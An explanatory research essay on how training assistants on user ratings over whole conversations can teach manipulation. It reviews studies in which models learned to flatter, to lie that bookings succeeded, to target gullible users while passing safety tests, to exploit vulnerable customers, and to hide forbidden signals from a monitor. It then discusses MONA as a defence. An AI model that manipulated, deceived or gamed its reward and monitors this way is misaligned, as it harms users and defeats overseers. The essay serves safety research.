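The policy can learn to manipulate the user without intending to. If it uses each opening half the time and then chooses the better second turn, its average is 75%. Praising boldness then has an advantage of +0.15 and becomes more common, whereas under the rater's scores its advantage would be −0.15. The update favours a clarifying question in the same way, because the formula treats later reward the same whether it comes from learning what the user wants or from changing what they want.

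*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or flattery, raised people's trust in a model. A user who trusts the assistant more after its first answer may well check the second less carefully.

### Manipulation learned from simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the ratings of simulated users. In each round, the model talked with the users and the trainer collected the conversations with especially good or bad ratings. It then updated the model with Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), a method that learns from separate good and bad examples instead of pairs. The experiments covered four situations:

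| Situation | Assistant's turns | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user tells a therapy chatbot about a harmful urge | 1 | To encourage it |
| A user wants to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails | 2 | To claim that the booking succeeded |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | 2 | To leave out the dangers |
| A user asks a political question | 1 | To agree strongly with the user's views |

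The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the original model mostly behaved well. It also appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

The third situation comes closest to the restaurant example. If the simulated user tried the harmful activity, they had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model could therefore raise a later rating by changing what the user did before giving it. Williams and colleagues concede that this set-up is unrealistic.

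They also tested what happens when only a few users reward bad advice. In the therapy conversations, the descriptions of as few as 2% of users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and these users gave good ratings when it encouraged harmful behaviour. The model learned to encourage that behaviour in those users and gave the others appropriate advice. This also happened when the descriptions differed in other ways, so it didn't depend on telling the model that the users were gullible.

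Such a policy is hard to detect from average behaviour. Someone who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user. The trained model also scored the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to mix ordinary safety data into the training, up to 75% of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations, but it improved scores on the safety tests, so the model looked safer than it was.

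The other remedy used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before each update. This often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and began misleading users to talk them out of travelling, for example by raising doubts about the weather. In the therapy and political conversations, the filter removed much of the harmful material, but the model still learned to behave badly from borderline conversations that passed.

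These experiments show that training on ratings can teach a model targeted manipulation, at least when simulated users reward it, but not that longer conversations make the problem worse. Williams and colleagues also trained over as many as ten steps, but the training was unstable and harm didn't increase significantly compared with one or two steps. They attribute this to their optimiser and expect better methods to learn more effective manipulation, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

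*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) trained policies on single replies and on conversations with a simulated user, and found that the policy exploited the same patterns in both kinds of training. Many replies began with "Okay", for example. Training on conversations could have discouraged this, because a reward model that sees the same opening repeatedly in the history might start to penalise it. The reward for a conversation was the average score of its replies, so the experiment didn't test what happens when the reward depends only on a final verdict.

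El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, found a similar problem when models competed for simulated audiences. A 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, and a 7.5% increase in social-media engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The models competed by writing advertisements, campaign messages and posts, so this too is evidence about the effect of the reward, not the number of turns.

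### Do real users reward it?

In April 2025, an OpenAI update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began to withdraw it three days later.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI gives no figures for how much each change contributed.

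The tests before release didn't prevent the mistake. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, the results of its other automatic tests looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions.

This episode is evidence about user feedback, not about optimising whole conversations, because the process OpenAI describes tunes single responses. Such tuning can teach a model to please the user immediately, as in the restaurant example when the user starts the conversation already convinced.

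OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes it to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which should discourage flattery that users later regret. But this also gives the model more time to influence what satisfies users, and someone who has come to rely on constant approval may remain satisfied for months.

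*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found similar evidence in ratings from users of another company's model, Anthropic's Claude. The paper used software to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations by whether they could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. About one in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms received a thumbs-up more often than average.

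The potential for distorted beliefs usually grew during the conversation. Typically, the user sought confirmation of a belief, the assistant gave it, and the user then made a larger claim based on that belief. Sharma and colleagues also found that a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies didn't reliably discourage such behaviour.

This makes it more plausible that some users would reward manipulation. But it doesn't show that the assistant caused their satisfaction, because people who want confirmation may give high ratings to anything that provides it. People who leave ratings may also differ from other users.

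### What a capable model could exploit

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the policy at least occasionally tries, and current models can already argue against a customer's interests when instructed to. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models a commercial aim hidden from the customer. In one example, an airline customer who says that money is extremely tight asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without the aim, the model always recommended the refund. When told to promote the voucher, it used the customer's lack of money as a reason to choose the voucher.

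To measure such targeting, Jiang and colleagues sent pairs of messages that differed in one sentence, such as whether money was tight or no problem. They then calculated

(increase in exploitation for the vulnerable customer) − (increase for the other customer),

where each increase is the change in the share of exploitative replies when the model gets the hidden aim. For nine open models together, the result was 10.4 percentage points for money problems and 6.7 for distress. Customers who said they knew little about the subject were exploited slightly less than those who claimed to know it well. One of OpenAI's models, GPT-6.1-sol, hardly ever followed the hidden aim.

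These models received instructions rather than training, and wrote only one reply. But the experiment shows that a model can recognise a vulnerability from a single sentence and exploit it. It also suggests that filtering training data will be difficult, because language models without special training identified exploitative replies with an average accuracy of at most 62%, compared with 50% for guessing.

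Models are now more persuasive than skilled people in conversations of several turns. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran 18,978 text conversations for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, in which a model or a person argued for a political position or asked for a donation. The political conversations typically lasted six turns. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters moved people's agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the models moved it by 4.6 points more.

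In the donation experiment, people could give away any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a conversation about something else, professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 by 21.3 pence.

The models' advantage seems to come from how much they can say. They wrote 294 words per message, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to human speed and length, the number of claims fell to about 12 and the models did no better than coached debaters.

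The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and the share of false claims barely correlated (0.05) with whether people thought their partner had lied. Rewarding a policy for convincing the user therefore encourages it to make more claims but gives it little reason to check them.

The models' effect on opinions also faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. A rating given at the end of the conversation would therefore reflect much more of the persuasion than one collected months later. However, frequent conversations could renew the effect.

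Hackenburg and colleagues only prompted existing models, so none of this shows that training on conversations produces this kind of persuasion. Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4o-based advisers with a hidden objective raised the odds that people chose the worse option five- to eightfold, yet people still rated them as helpful. This suggests that final ratings wouldn't prevent such persuasion.

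### MONA: short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

One way to remove the incentive is to stop later rewards from affecting earlier turns. *MONA* (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) combines this with an overseer who judges whether each step is likely to help.

Instead of the expected return from the current turn to the end of the conversation, MONA maximises

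r_I(sₜ, aₜ) + r_A(sₜ, aₜ),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's approval, meaning their estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what actually happens next.

In the restaurant example, an overseer who thinks the user will need an accurate picture of the risks will approve of a first reply that explains them. The later thumbs-up doesn't count towards the first turn, so it doesn't train the policy to praise boldness there. The policy can still learn to ask clarifying questions if the overseer expects the answers to help.

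The approval has to reflect what the overseer thinks is good for the user. If the overseer instead scored each turn by perfectly predicting the thumbs-up, praising boldness would score 0.9 and MONA would learn the same manipulation, because per-turn scores that equal long-run value lead to the same policy as optimising the whole conversation.

Farquhar and colleagues call a strategy a multi-step reward hack if at least two of its steps are needed for the high reward. They prove that ordinary training gives a policy an incentive to influence all later states and rewards, while MONA leaves only an incentive to influence the current reward and approval. Under MONA, a policy could still try to mislead the overseer about its current step.

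They tested this in three artificial tasks. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. One reward checked that the tests were correct but not that they covered the problem, and another counted how many tests the code passed. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same answer. MONA earned less measured reward but produced code that did better on separate, thorough tests. Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards affected the first step.

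In another task, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned to signal nationality through the tone of the rewritten text. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances with concern. When the model was trained with MONA, changing the nationality didn't affect its decisions, and it scored about as well as possible without that information.

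The last task was a small grid game in which a program had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected the box going in, but the program could block the camera with one box and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) summarises released data from a neural-network version, in which the program cheated this way in 91.5% of games after ordinary training and in none after training with MONA.

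MONA works only if the approval doesn't depend on real outcomes. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues also tested approving each summary by how well a fixed copy of the model then decided. The hidden signals returned, because the fixed copy responded to them too. By the same reasoning, the assistant that Wu and colleagues trained on simulations of the next few turns lacks MONA's protection, even though each update concerned a single reply. A misleading reply gets a higher reward if it makes the simulated user happier two turns later.

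### What MONA costs and what it leaves unsolved

With MONA, a policy can learn only plans whose steps its overseer can recognise as useful in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably have disapproved of it, so a policy trained with MONA would have had difficulty learning it.

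A tutor might similarly discover that a certain kind of student learns best from an unusual sequence of questions. If the overseer can't see why the sequence works, a tutor trained with MONA won't learn to use it. Farquhar and colleagues accept this drawback for future systems whose strategies people can't evaluate, but they don't recommend MONA for current systems. Developers can still find and correct many reward hacks, as Cursor did when its coding agent asked needless questions.

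MONA also doesn't prevent harm within a single step. Farquhar and colleagues say it can't cure sycophancy in individual replies. In the restaurant example, a model trained with MONA would still tell an already convinced user to invest, unless the overseer's disapproval outweighed the user's thumbs-up. A single 294-word message is also long enough to do a lot of persuading. Making steps shorter than a message would give the overseer less to check at once, but users can only reply to complete messages.

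A compromise is to count rewards from the next few steps and rely on approval after that. In the grid game, looking further ahead made the program more likely to cheat, but it also helped the program finish the task when the overseer's forecasts contained errors. How far ahead it should look therefore depended on how accurate those forecasts were.

Heath tried to replace the perfect forecasts in this game with learned ones. In his best run, the program never cheated, but it completed the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with perfect forecasts. He trained it for 1,536 steps, while the original experiment used about a million, so the poor result may just mean that it hadn't learned much yet.

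The experiments with language models had only two steps, and none of the three tasks included a user whose beliefs could change. MONA's theory applies to conversations, but none of these studies tested whether it prevents manipulation in them while still allowing useful questions.

### The dispute over long-horizon reward

The case for long-horizon reward is that people often misjudge single turns. They may underrate a clarifying question, or approve of a false claim that a booking succeeded, which looks helpful until the user reaches the airport. If overseers can't foresee these consequences, having them approve each turn in advance preserves their mistakes. Farquhar and colleagues cite a proposal to reduce sycophancy by showing raters a simulation of what happens afterwards.

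The argument against rewarding later outcomes is that raters may not understand how the policy obtained a good one. In the booking example, a rating collected at the airport would penalise the false confirmation, which an immediate rating rewards. But it might not penalise an assistant that had persuaded the user not to travel, because that user would never discover that the booking had failed.

The risk of harmful behaviour depends largely on whether the policy can influence the measure of success. If hidden tests score a program, the policy can't change the result by persuasion, although it may find gaps in the tests. It can influence a user's satisfaction directly, and a judge who reads the transcript may be misled by the same arguments as the user. Long-horizon reward is therefore easier to justify for programming than for relationship advice.

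An experiment could measure how harm changes with the horizon. Researchers would train copies of one model on the same users' ratings, each with a different horizon, so that a turn receives credit for the next one, two, four or eight turns. They would then compare the ratings with an outcome that the model can't improve by pleasing the user, such as whether the user understands the relevant facts or picks the better of two products. The supporters of long-horizon reward are right about that task if both ratings and outcomes improve with the horizon, and their opponents are right if ratings rise while outcomes get worse.

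Researchers could test whether early turns set up later ones by keeping the trained policy's first turn and letting the original model continue. In the restaurant example, after the first turn's praise for boldness, the original model would advise against investing, and thumbs-ups would fall to 20%. If the first turn instead asked a useful question, the answer should still help another competent model. Farquhar and colleagues ran a similar check on the loan task, using a fixed model to make the decision. They found that training first produced a hack that needed little coordination between the steps, and later a better hack that relied on coordination.

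How much MONA reduces performance depends on how well overseers can predict whether a turn will help the user. Researchers could test this by asking overseers to score turns before and after seeing the rest of the conversation, then comparing both scores with how much the user benefited. Suppose the overseers recognise the value of asking in only 80% of ambiguous requests like the one in the first section, and the policy guesses in the rest. The policy would then average 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.80 instead of 0.85. That loss might be acceptable if it avoids manipulation, but it would be too large if overseers missed most of the useful questions.

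All of these tests should report results for susceptible users separately, since harm to 2% of people barely changes an average. The paired messages that Jiang and colleagues used would work here too, with training replacing the hidden aim. Researchers should also question participants again some months later, when much of the immediate persuasion has faded. Williams and colleagues avoided real users partly because of cost and possible ethical problems, so the first studies with real users would have to use low-stakes decisions, such as which of two inexpensive products to buy.
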